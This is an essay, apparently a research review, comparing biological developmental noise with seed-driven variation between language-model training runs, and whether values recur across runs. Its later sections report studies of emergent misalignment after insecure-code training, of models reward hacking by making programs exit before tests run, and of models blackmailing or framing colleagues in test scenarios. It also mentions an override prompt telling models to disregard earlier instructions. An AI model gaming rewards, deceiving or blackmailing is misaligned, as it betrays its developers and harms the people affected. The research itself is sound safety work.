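Chemical marks on the DNA are another candidate explanation for why identical twins differ. Plomin reports that identical twins correlate at only 0.14 on average across hundreds of thousands of places where such marks can occur. The correlation can be low even if twins differ little, because where nearly everyone has the same mark, there is little real variation and measurement error can keep the correlation low. Parental love in the earlier example had a low correlation for a similar reason.

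### Limits of the twin method

The most familiar criticism of twin studies is that people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins. If this makes identical twins more similar, researchers will mistake an effect of treatment for an effect of genes. Critics can also point to DNA studies. Schwaba and colleagues report that common genetic variants account for only about 10% of the variation in personality, far less than the 30–60% estimated from twin and family studies. They suggest that the DNA studies miss rare variants and the effects of genes acting in combination. These criticisms, if correct, would change how researchers divide identical twins' similarity between genes (A) and shared environment (C), but not how much the twins differ.

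Twins' influence on each other is a more serious problem, because it changes the identical-twin correlation. Twins who copy each other's opinions will be more alike than two people with the same genes and parents who don't influence each other, and twins who try to be different will be less alike. The similar correlations for twins raised together and apart suggest that neither effect is large for personality, but copying may matter more for politics. The research on authoritarianism found that differences in the population widened between adolescence and adulthood because of surroundings that twins share with each other but not with their other siblings. If these surroundings include the twins' influence on each other, the correlations for political views are higher than they would be without it.

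The simple model also leaves out links between genes and experience. Schwaba and colleagues give the example of people whose genes incline them to seek thrills, so they go to dangerous places and have more accidents. The model counts those accidents as genetic, since identical twins tend to seek out the same places. If an experience affects people differently depending on their genes, and only one twin has that experience, the model counts the result as non-shared environment.

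Finally, twins raised together grow up in the same country at the same time, so their correlation can't show how different either might have been elsewhere. A third of the studies that Polderman and colleagues pooled used American twins, while Africa, Asia and South America together supplied less than 6%. This limitation matters more for values than for personality, because upbringing and culture seem to affect values more. Polderman and colleagues single out religion as a trait on which the shared environment appears to have a substantial influence. Identical twins raised in one devout household may well agree about God, but they would probably agree much less if one had been adopted in Utah and the other in Osaka.

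## Why training runs with the same recipe give different models

Developers can train a language model twice under conditions far more alike than a breeder can maintain in two cages. A training recipe specifies the data, the model's architecture, the settings and the procedure, and a training run is one complete execution of that recipe. Unless developers take special care, two runs of the same recipe produce different models.

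### How developers train a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. At each training step, a program feeds the model a batch of text, checks how much probability it gave to the tokens that came next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. The usual score is the loss, the average of −log(probability of the correct token). The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 50%, and 2.30 if it gave 10%.

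Pretraining, the long first stage, uses mostly web text. It took 90 to 95% of the computation for the base models in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on a family of fully open models. A shorter stage on better text follows, which used 100 billion tokens in the later *Olmo 3* (2025). Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. It often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

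Training involves chance at several points. The starting weights are random because units that started the same would receive the same adjustments and could never learn different functions. The order of the training text is also random. In reinforcement learning, the model draws its answers at random from its own probabilities, so two runs soon learn from different answers.

Training runs often give different models even when they share a seed, the number that fixes their pseudo-random choices. This happens because computers round, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds to 100, adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into thousands of parts and combine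 them in an order that can vary.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) also reports that different kinds of chip generate different random numbers from the same seed, and that changing the number of machines can change the order of the data. The team fixed the order of all these operations and trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters. An outsider can repeat any step of that training exactly on an ordinary computer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also reports deterministic operations throughout training. Developers can therefore remove hardware noise if they accept some extra work and often some loss of speed, whereas no breeder can stop the molecules in an embryo from moving at random. But even without hardware noise, the same recipe gives a different model when the seed changes.

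### Differences between models and differences between answers

A single model can also give different answers to the same question, because chat programs usually draw each token at random from the model's probabilities. This corresponds to variation within one crayfish, while differences between training runs correspond to differences between sisters. Researchers can remove most of the variation within a model by always taking the most probable token, but rounding can still make its answers differ between types of GPU, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

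The choice of test questions also adds uncertainty. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same additional training of a model, changing only the seed, and always took the most probable token when generating answers. With 1,000 test questions, the margin of error for any one model was 3.4 percentage points, but the variation between runs was about twice as large. Testing a single run would therefore have given a misleadingly precise estimate of what the recipe produces.

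### How a tiny difference grows

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, compared the sources of randomness by varying one at a time and holding everything else fixed. For each source, they trained a small network 100 times to sort photographs into ten categories.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Photographs on which two runs disagreed |
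|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the data | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random cropping and flipping of photographs | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Low-level GPU operations | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |

Rounding differences in the GPU mattered as much as a new set of starting weights. To find the smallest change that would have the same effect, the researchers altered one weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The altered network's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.18 points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, the gap had shrunk to about 0.1 points, with both networks near 90%. When they repeated this with a different weight each time, the finished networks varied roughly as much as those in the table.

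The two runs separate because each adjustment depends on all the current weights. One altered weight slightly changes the adjustments to the others, so by the next step many weights differ slightly. Whether the gap closes depends on the shape of the loss. If the loss forms a single valley, both runs end at the bottom, and Summers and Dinneen found that networks with only one layer did stay together. Deeper networks have many valleys, and a tiny difference can determine which one a run enters.

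Varying all four sources in the table together gave a standard deviation of 0.26 points, close to the 0.22 to 0.25 from varying each one alone. If their variances added up, it would have been √(0.23² + 0.25² + 0.23² + 0.22²), or 0.47 points. Evidently the sources don't make separate contributions to the spread. Varying any one of them is enough to make runs diverge, and the training process then spreads the runs about equally far apart, whichever source was varied.

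Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found a similar pattern in language models with 300 million parameters. They trained five models per condition and measured the standard deviation of the final loss:

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of loss |
|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | 0.0082 |
| Starting weights only | 0.0076 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 |

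If the two sources of variation simply added up, the first figure would be about 0.0105. Five models are too few to rule that out, since a standard deviation estimated from five values can easily be off by a third. The evidence against simple addition comes mainly from the photograph experiment, which had 100 runs per row, and the language model results are consistent with it. If the pattern holds, fixing only the starting weights or only the data order removes very little of the variation. It also makes little sense to ask what percentage of the spread is due to the starting weights, just as there was no sensible way to divide the difference between two cloned sisters into a part due to accident and a part due to experience.

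### When a run is most sensitive

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) investigated when small changes during training matter. They trained an image network up to a chosen moment, copied it, altered the copy slightly, and trained both to the end with identical data and no other randomness. They then blended the finished weights in different proportions and measured the loss of each blend to find out whether the two networks had ended in the same valley. If the blends have clearly higher loss than the two finished networks, a ridge separates them.

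At the very start of training, changing a single weight reliably put the copy in a different valley. The same changes had much less effect when made only 0.5% of the way through. Halfway through, only a very large change, about 10% of the size of the starting weights, produced a ridge between the copy and the original. Rearranging the copy's units to match the original's didn't remove the ridges, so the networks had probably learned different functions, not the same function with its parts in a different order. The paper's title fits loosely, because the gap between the networks didn't grow exponentially, as it would in a textbook chaotic system.

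Summers and Dinneen had concluded that the start of training is not particularly sensitive. When they kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data and then let them diverge, final accuracy varied almost as much as when the runs differed from the start. This is compatible with what Kwok and colleagues found, because Summers and Dinneen let fresh randomness in for the remaining 90% of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues made a single change. The two teams also measured different things, and networks in the same valley can give different answers to individual examples. The earliest steps probably settle which valley a run enters, and later chance events affect where in the valley it ends up.

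This explains why developers can sometimes improve a model by averaging the weights from several runs. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, they ran the last stage of base training three times with different data orders and averaged the three results into one better model. The three runs shared a long period of earlier training and were presumably still in one valley. When Kim and colleagues averaged the weights of models they had pretrained separately, the result did little better than guessing on standard tests.

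Post-training starts from a pretrained model, and Kwok and colleagues found pretrained networks far more stable than new ones. But more pretraining didn't always make them more stable. They took BERT, an older language model, at three points in its pretraining and trained each version further on five language tasks. On two of the tasks, the version with the most pretraining was the least stable. Longer pretraining also reduced stability in an OLMo model that they trained on math problems.

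### Similar scores, different answers

A developer who repeats a run and gets the same test score might conclude that the models are practically the same. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, provide the best evidence against this for small language models. Their collection has fifty pretraining runs, ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Within a size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent from seed to seed. The team also compared individual answers using Cohen's kappa,

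$\kappa = (p_o - p_e) / (1 - p_e)$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5 on the two tests that the team reports in most detail. With four equally popular options, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer about 62% of the time. Some of the disagreement must come from questions these small models could only guess at. Stronger models would agree more, if only because two models that are each right 90% of the time have to agree on at least 80% of the questions.

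The networks that sorted photographs were about 90% accurate and disagreed with each other on 10.7% of the photographs. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have disagreed on 18% or slightly more, so about half of each network's errors were specific to that network. These errors hardly affect average accuracy, because each run gets some different photographs wrong but about the same number in total.

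Differences between runs can also cancel out when scores from several tests are averaged. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues repeated the last tenth of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training on three different sets of text. The average over ten tests stayed between 55.5 and 55.7, with a standard deviation of 0.1, while single tests had standard deviations of up to 0.9. If the ten scores had varied independently, their average would have had a standard deviation of about 0.16, so cancellation is enough to explain the steady average. These runs shared the first 90% of their training, so they are a poor guide to how much full runs differ. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in test accuracy among eight full runs of 1.3-billion-parameter models, even when only the starting weights varied.

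Some runs turn out very different from others with the same recipe. Two of the ten PolyPythias runs with 410 million parameters went visibly wrong, with sudden jumps in loss and unusual accuracy. Statistics of their weights departed from the normal pattern long before their scores fell, but van der Wal and colleagues could reliably predict the final scores from these statistics only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

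### Coming together and moving apart

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed five of the ten seeds at each size through training. Instead of comparing chosen answers, they compared the full probabilities that two models give to the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$KL(A \| B) = \sum_x p_A(x) \log \frac{p_A(x)}{p_B(x)}$

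This measure is zero when models A and B give every token $x$ the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. The team found four phases.

| Training steps | What the models base their predictions on | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | Nothing yet, so all tokens are about equally likely | Steady |
| 16–256 | How common each token is overall | Rises sharply |
| 256–2,000 | Increasingly, the preceding text | Falls sharply |
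| 2,000 to the end | The preceding text, including patterns that recur in it | Rises slowly in larger models |

The loss fell throughout, so in the third phase the models improved while becoming less alike. To see how this can happen, suppose that after some phrase the next word is "mat" half the time and "sofa" half the time. Two untrained models both give 25% to each of four words: "mat", "sofa" and two others. Their loss is 1.39 and their divergence is zero. Later, one gives 70% to "mat" and 30% to "sofa", and the other does the reverse. Each model's loss has fallen to 0.78, but their divergence has risen to 0.34.

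In the last phase, larger models converged faster, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. Models converged well on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but on rare words they finished further apart than they had started. They also agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on function words. The largest of these models had only 410 million parameters, so the trend toward agreement may well go much further in current models, but these curves don't show where it stops.

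If separately trained models have learned partly different things, combining their predictions should help. In the example, averaging the two models' predictions gives 50% to each word and lowers the loss from 0.78 to 0.69, the lowest possible. Kim and colleagues found that averaging the predictions of three of their 300-million-parameter models gave a lower loss than they estimated for a single, infinitely large model trained on the same text. The individual models' losses differed by only a fraction of a percent, so comparing them would not have shown how much averaging could help.

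### The same plan with different parts

Models that perform similarly may or may not work the same way inside. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared four training runs of a 3-million-parameter model with 16 attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For many tokens in context, they measured how strongly each head pushed the model toward or away from the correct prediction. They then mapped the tokens, placing those with similar patterns close together.

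All four maps had much the same overall shape and developed in much the same way. Word endings, numbers and repeated phrases each tended to occupy the same region across maps. But the heads that did a given job, such as continuing a phrase that had appeared earlier in the text, differed from run to run. Similarly, the fly's dorsal cluster neurons form a predictable overall pattern even though the fate of each neuron is unpredictable. In the model, this variation may be harmless. The heads in a layer are interchangeable at the start, so chance has to determine which head does which job, and swapping two complete heads would leave the model's answers unchanged. Wang and colleagues caution that their model is very small and that such maps can distort distances.

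### Larger models and reinforcement learning

Repeating a large run is expensive, so evidence on larger models usually comes from about three seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested the effect of an extra stage before pretraining on 3-billion-parameter models, with three seeds per recipe. The effect kept its direction in every task category, so a change of recipe can matter more than a change of seed.

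Results from reinforcement learning vary more. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the standard deviation of scores on a programming test was about 0.7 to 1 point across three runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, and 0.5 points or less with a 32-billion-parameter model. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, the standard deviation was about 5 points. With that much variation, developers would need 16 runs of each recipe to confirm a 5-point improvement and about 100 to confirm a 2-point improvement, because the number of runs needed rises with the square of the precision.

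Test scores may also vary less between runs than other properties of a model. *Why2Speak* (2026) ran reinforcement learning three times with the same reward for accuracy and measured how much the model's actions depended on its written reasoning. The results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant on its own, so a team that stopped after one run could have reported an effect in either direction.

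## How far values and conduct differ between training runs

Two training runs of the same recipe can earn the same test score and still answer many questions differently, as the PolyPythias models did. When the questions are about facts, the models differ only in which mistakes they make. A difference in values has to meet a stricter standard, much as behavioral individuality in animals does. Suppose model A favors honesty over kindness more often than model B. If their values differ, this gap should persist when researchers repeat the questions, reword them or write new ones on the same theme, and it should be larger than sampling noise could easily produce.

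Sampling noise is easy to underestimate. Suppose two models, A and B, each answer 200 dilemmas once, with tokens drawn at random as usual, and A favors honesty in 62% of them and B in 54%. If the answers are independent, the 8-point gap has a standard error of about 5 points, and two identical models would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. If each model answers every dilemma ten times and the gap stays the same, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points and chance becomes an unlikely explanation. That result would still show only that the models differ on these 200 dilemmas.

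Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, show that a short list of questions can exaggerate how much training runs differ. They repeatedly trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, each time with a different schedule for how much each training step adjusted the model, and scored its answers to ordinary questions for harmlessness from 0 to 100. They then looked for the largest difference in harmlessness between two runs where the run that had learned the financial advice better also gave the more harmless answers. This gap was 18.8 points on 24 questions but only 4.1 on 200. The team sampled 50 answers to each question, so luck in individual answers can't explain most of the larger gap. The runs probably did differ on some of those 24 questions, but much less in harmlessness generally.

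Two models with the same overall rate of bad behavior can behave badly in entirely different ways, so *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of bad behavior separately. Its models were trained on different data, but equal scores can also mislead when comparing repeated runs.

Many experiments measure conduct, such as how often a model helps with a harmful request, because conduct is easier to score than values. Two models that differ in conduct may still have the same values, since one may be worse at recognizing harm.

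### An adoption study for models

An adoption study compares children with both their birth parents and their adoptive parents to see which they resemble more. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used a similar design to study language models in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had turned them into assistants by fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples. Each developer had used a different set of instructions and answers. The team fine-tuned each model separately on each set, with three seeds for each of the four combinations.

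They then measured 32 cognitive biases by comparing a model's answers to a neutral question with its answers to a version designed to trigger the bias. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked the model what share of something it would allocate, with or without first asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. Each bias score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no systematic bias.

When only the fine-tuning seed changed, bias scores varied slightly more between runs than knowledge-test scores did, and some biases were near zero in one run and much stronger in another. The team also averaged the three runs and compared the resulting 32 scores with those of the developers' own fine-tuned models. The correlations were 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, which the team takes as a sign that the pattern of biases largely persists despite chance in training. These correlations are only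 moderate, although part of the mismatch must come from the team's lighter fine-tuning method rather than from chance.

To compare whole patterns, the team treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models.

| Models grouped by | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Fine-tuning data | 1.24 | 1.28 |

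Models with different pretrained origins were about 12% further apart in their biases than models with the same origin. Models fine-tuned on different data were only 4% further apart than models fine-tuned on the same data. Biases therefore depended more on the pretrained model than on the fine-tuning data, and the team found the same pattern in models that other developers had made from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. But models with the same origin were still far apart. The pretrained model accounts for only about a fifth of the difference between two models with different origins, measured by squared distance, which corresponds to variance. Much of the rest may be seed effects and measurement noise.

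OLMo and T5 differ in their data, design and size, so comparing them is more like comparing two species than two sisters. All the runs from one pretrained model began with the same weights. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning leaves much of the effect of pretraining in place, but not whether two pretraining runs with the same recipe would produce the same biases. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, report that the particular pretraining run has more influence than its data on which harmful requests small models refuse.

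### Harmful requests

Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the training examples are harmless. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested how much this effect varies between runs. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on each of two general instruction datasets, with five random seeds per combination. After each of five passes through the data, they gave the models 440 unsafe requests and used another model to judge how many they fulfilled.

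Fine-tuning substantially raised this share for every combination of model and data, but the size of the increase was less reproducible than its direction. In the most extreme case, five Llama models that differed only in their seed fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests. That 9-point gap is about 40 requests, which would matter to a developer deciding whether a model was safe enough to release.

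Some of that gap comes from chance rather than training, because the models apparently sampled their answers at random in this test. If every answer were an independent draw, repeated tests of a single model would have a standard deviation of about 2 points, and five tests would typically span nearly 5. The actual spread from sampling should be smaller, since a model will treat many requests the same way every time. A span of 9 points is more than sampling would normally produce, but it is also partly luck because it is the widest of 20 spans (four combinations after each of five passes). Differences between runs probably contributed, but this span isn't enough to estimate how much.

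Fraser and colleagues also tested the models by having them choose the most probable token at every step. On average, the Llama models were less harmful this way, but results from different seeds overlapped considerably. A researcher who had trained only one model might have reached a different conclusion about whether randomly sampled answers are more harmful.

### Political and religious opinions

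Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, come closer to measuring values. They took American survey questions on which the majority answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, differ. They then trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on mixtures of the two groups' answers, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. To measure where a model ended up, they counted its answers that matched each group's majority:

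$\text{agreement} = \dfrac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$

Here $n_1$ is the number of matches with the first group and $n_2$ the number with the second. A score of 0.5 means the model matches both groups equally often.

Training exaggerated the imbalance in the data. For instance, a Llama model's agreement with Democrats was 0.72 when 60% of the examples had the Democratic answer and 0.26 when 40% did. These scores are for reworded versions of questions in the training data. On questions the data did not cover, the models shifted in the same direction but less.

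The team used five sequences of post-training methods. All began with imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. Some added reinforcement learning, preference training (which makes a chosen answer more likely than a rejected one), or both. For the political questions, the team repeated everything with three seeds, and the exaggeration appeared with all of them. The next table gives the typical standard deviation of the agreement score across seeds.

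| Training sequence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Imitation, preference training | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Imitation, reinforcement learning | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Imitation, preference training, reinforcement learning | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| Imitation, reinforcement learning, preference training | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.076 |

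These differences are small compared with the effect of the data. With a standard deviation of 0.042, two runs of the Llama model would differ by about 0.05 on average, while moving the mixture from 40% to 60% changed its score by 0.46. Reinforcement learning made the results less consistent in two of the three models when it directly followed imitation. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because each run then learns from its own answers, which differ from those of other runs.

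The figures may understate how much chance matters when the data are nearly balanced. They average over all eleven mixtures, including those with only one group's answers, where agreement is close to 0 or 1 and has little room to vary. Near an even split, a small change in the mixture changes the score a lot, so small accidents probably have larger effects there too. A developer who doesn't intend to favor either party is likely to have nearly balanced data.

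The opinions persisted when the team reworded the prompt, for example by asking which statement was closer to the model's own view. But models with the same agreement score were not always equally firm. When prompted to disregard earlier instructions and choose the opposing party's answer, Llama models that were neutral after the first stage of training switched on about 33% of questions. Those with a clear preference after that stage switched on only 5–7%. This difference is between training recipes, but it shows that models with equal questionnaire scores can behave differently in use.

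### When chance outweighs the recipe

The opinion experiment changed the training data greatly. When two training recipes differ less, chance can have a larger effect than the choice between them. In *Why2Speak*, an 8-billion-parameter model read group conversations and decided whether an assistant should speak. *Why2Speak* compared a reward for correct decisions with one that also encouraged the model to depend on its own written reasoning. This dependence matters for oversight because reasoning that doesn't affect a decision is a poor guide to it.

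The reward for correct decisions gave the three results mentioned earlier, which ranged from −0.070 to +0.110 and averaged 0.029. The new reward gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063, an average of 0.084. The difference between the averages is about as large as its standard error, so the new reward may have had no effect.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports a similar problem in a larger model, with about 35 billion parameters, trained by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. The researchers taught the model to reason in Greek and repeated one recipe with three random seeds.

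| Seed | Test score | Answers without the requested final line | Greek share of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 10% | 100% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 41% | 100% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 3% | 100% |

The 7.7-point gap in test scores was larger than any effect of data or recipe that the researchers had measured. One run also ignored the requested answer format on 41% of questions, and another on only 3%. Yet all three runs reasoned entirely in Greek, which the original model never did in 1,000 attempts. A plausible explanation is that every reasoning example pushed the model toward Greek, while the examples gave it less guidance about the final line. If so, a recipe can produce one habit reliably while another still varies by chance between runs.

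Reinforcement learning can also give consistent results. *Correctness vs Efficiency* trained models to write programs and varied which test cases counted toward the reward. This changed the balance between programs that failed by giving wrong answers and programs that failed by using too much time or memory. With three seeds per setting, that balance varied much less between runs with the same setting than between settings, in models with 7 billion and with 32 billion parameters. At the larger size, two of the settings gave almost the same test score (61.7% and 61.6%), so in that case the setting affected the kind of mistake more reliably than the number of mistakes.

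### Broad misconduct after narrow training

Emergent misalignment is bad conduct that appears across many situations after training on a narrow task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. It would be particularly worrying if this varied by chance between runs, because a developer might test one run, find nothing wrong and then get a different result from the next.

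Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models from four families. They trained each one on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and trained another copy on secure code for comparison. The models then completed 240 neutral sentences, three times each. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A model trained on secure code ended the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 10. The team ran the whole experiment with two seeds, and five models showed a statistically significant effect with at least one of them:

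| Model | Parameters (billions) | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only two of the 12 models showed a significant effect with both seeds, three did with only one seed, and the other seven did with neither. Schreiber and Goldstein call those three inconsistent, which is somewhat too strong. Llama's first result, 0.99, was almost as large as Qwen3-235B's significant 1.02, and in all three models both results were in the same direction. A significant result and a nonsignificant one can easily come from the same underlying effect. Still, the Llama result doubled from one seed to the other, and two seeds are too few to tell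 how often another seed would give a result near zero.

The second seed also gave the larger effect in all five models. If a seed's effect in one model were unrelated to its effect in the others, there would be a 1 in 16 chance of the same seed coming out ahead in all five. That could well be a coincidence, but if each seed set the same order of examples for every model, one order may have been more harmful than the other.

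Chance also affected when the misconduct appeared. The team checked each model every few steps over about 40 training steps. For Qwen3-235B, the last version without a detectable effect came at step 24 in one run and step 12 in the other. A developer who had seen only the first run might have stopped the second at step 20, expecting it to be safe. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the last version without a detectable effect came at step 8 in both runs.

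*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. If incidental features of the examples can turn the effect on or off, a training recipe close to the boundary could produce misalignment in some runs and not in others, while the outcome further from the boundary may be quite predictable. When Zhang and colleagues varied the schedule of training on bad financial advice, no run that learned the advice as well as the others behaved much better than they did.

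A reinforcement learning run can also go wrong when the model discovers how to cheat. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B programming problems with incorrect tests. The model could earn the reward by cheating, for example by making its program exit before any test ran. They then scored the model's broader misconduct with an automated auditor and two scenarios in which it could blackmail someone or frame a colleague.

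Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries, so a run that doesn't happen to try a trick may never learn it. Models that learned to cheat behaved worse in general, while runs that never learned to cheat did not. A single accident early in training could therefore affect a model's conduct broadly.

Jose and Stastny also tested a recipe that they hoped would prevent the broader misconduct. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 documents that described this kind of cheating as acceptable and useful to developers. The recipe backfired, with the four runs that used the documents getting misconduct scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without them. There are 126 ways to choose four scores from nine, so the probability that the four highest would all fall in the first group by chance is 1/126, or about 0.008. The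 recipe clearly mattered more than the run here, but the worst of the four runs still scored about 50% higher than the best, even though they shared a recipe and a pretrained model.

### From the tested models to current ones

In nearly all of these experiments, the runs start from the same pretrained model and repeat only the last part of training. Networks that separate late in training tend to end up more alike than networks that separate at the start, so complete runs of the same recipe would probably differ more than these did. Researchers have repeated complete pretraining with models of up to about 3 billion parameters, less than a two-hundredth of the size of DeepSeek-V3.1, but mainly to compare test scores.

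Researchers have repeated fine-tuning on much larger models, but only briefly. The 671-billion-parameter models went through about 40 steps on a single narrow task, with two seeds each. The 70-billion-parameter model in the cheating experiment normally had 24 steps of reinforcement learning on 103 problems. Developers of current systems use much longer post-training on many kinds of task, which allows more time for chance differences to accumulate but also more opportunity for training to correct them. The closed models in these experiments, such as GPT-4o, are available for outsiders to fine-tune through OpenAI. Outsiders can't repeat the company's own pretraining and post-training, so they can't measure how much the finished models would vary.

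The effect of size is also uncertain. The convergence that Fehlauer and colleagues found among their larger models and the steadier programming scores at 32 billion parameters both suggest that runs of larger models will be more alike. But emergent misalignment appeared with both seeds only in models above 200 billion parameters, and the two runs of DeepSeek-V3.1 differed more than those of the other four models in the table. Runs of larger models may well be more alike in predictions and skills without being equally alike in conduct.

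## Whether biological noise predicts inconsistent AI values

We still have to rely partly on extrapolation to judge whether two complete runs of a large model would share their values. The animal research we might be tempted to use as a guide can support either answer.

### The case that values will differ

One argument goes as follows:

1. Animals with the same genes and surroundings develop lasting differences in behavior.
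2. These differences arise because development amplifies chance events.
3. Training also amplifies chance events.
4. A model's values come from its training, so amplified chance events can change them.
5. Therefore, two runs of the same recipe will probably end up with different values.

The premises about animals and training are well supported. Cloned mollies that swim faster than their sisters in the first week still tend to do so in the tenth, and changing one weight of a network by the smallest possible amount can affect training as much as starting from new weights. Reinforcement learning amplifies chance further because a model learns from its own answers. It tries its favored strategies more often, so it collects more reward for them and favors them even more. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this "rich-get-richer dynamics".

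An urn of colored balls shows how much such a process can magnify luck. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball, and each time a ball is drawn at random, it is put back with another of the same color. The share of red balls eventually settles, and it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each color, the final share is usually near 50%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. Luck matters much less when the starting tendencies are strong, as many of a pretrained model's habits presumably are.

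*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes an extreme example. Zhong had a small chat model rate its own answers from 0 to 9, without any criteria, and used the ratings as the reward. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same questions in the same order, with one of two wordings of the rating request. The resulting models were very different. One claimed human-like feelings, another became a Party loyalist, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. Zhong calls this a toy project, and developers don't normally let a model invent its own standards, but it shows that chance can change a model greatly when nobody specifies what a good answer is.

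The argument is weak where it infers what chance will change from what chance can change. Lasting differences needn't be large. In random-walk simulations by Ehlman and colleagues, repeatability was close to 1 however small the noise was. Research on clones therefore gives reason to expect some persistent differences between runs, but it doesn't show how large they will be, or whether they will affect a model's values or only its style.

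In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope (2023) argues that once the learning process and the data are fixed, the resulting mind has few remaining degrees of freedom. This is a reason to expect only small differences between minds trained the same way. He cites research in which parts of separately trained networks worked together, and an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters that researchers trained by adjusting only 40 numbers.

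But 40 numbers still allow for many differences. Even if each had only two settings, there would be about a trillion combinations, and one number would be enough to make a model more or less honest. Pope's examples are also about how networks represent images and words, and two models could represent the world in much the same way but have different values. Identical twins have very similar brains, yet their personalities differ about two-thirds as much as those of strangers.

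### The case that values will recur

The opposite argument also starts from animals:

1. Developmental noise scatters individuals around an outcome typical of their species.
2. That outcome recurs because strong pressures, common to all the individuals, keep development close to it.
3. Runs of one recipe share their data and their rewards, which are also strong common pressures.
4. These pressures determine a model's central values.
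5. Therefore, the central values will recur, and runs will differ mainly in details.

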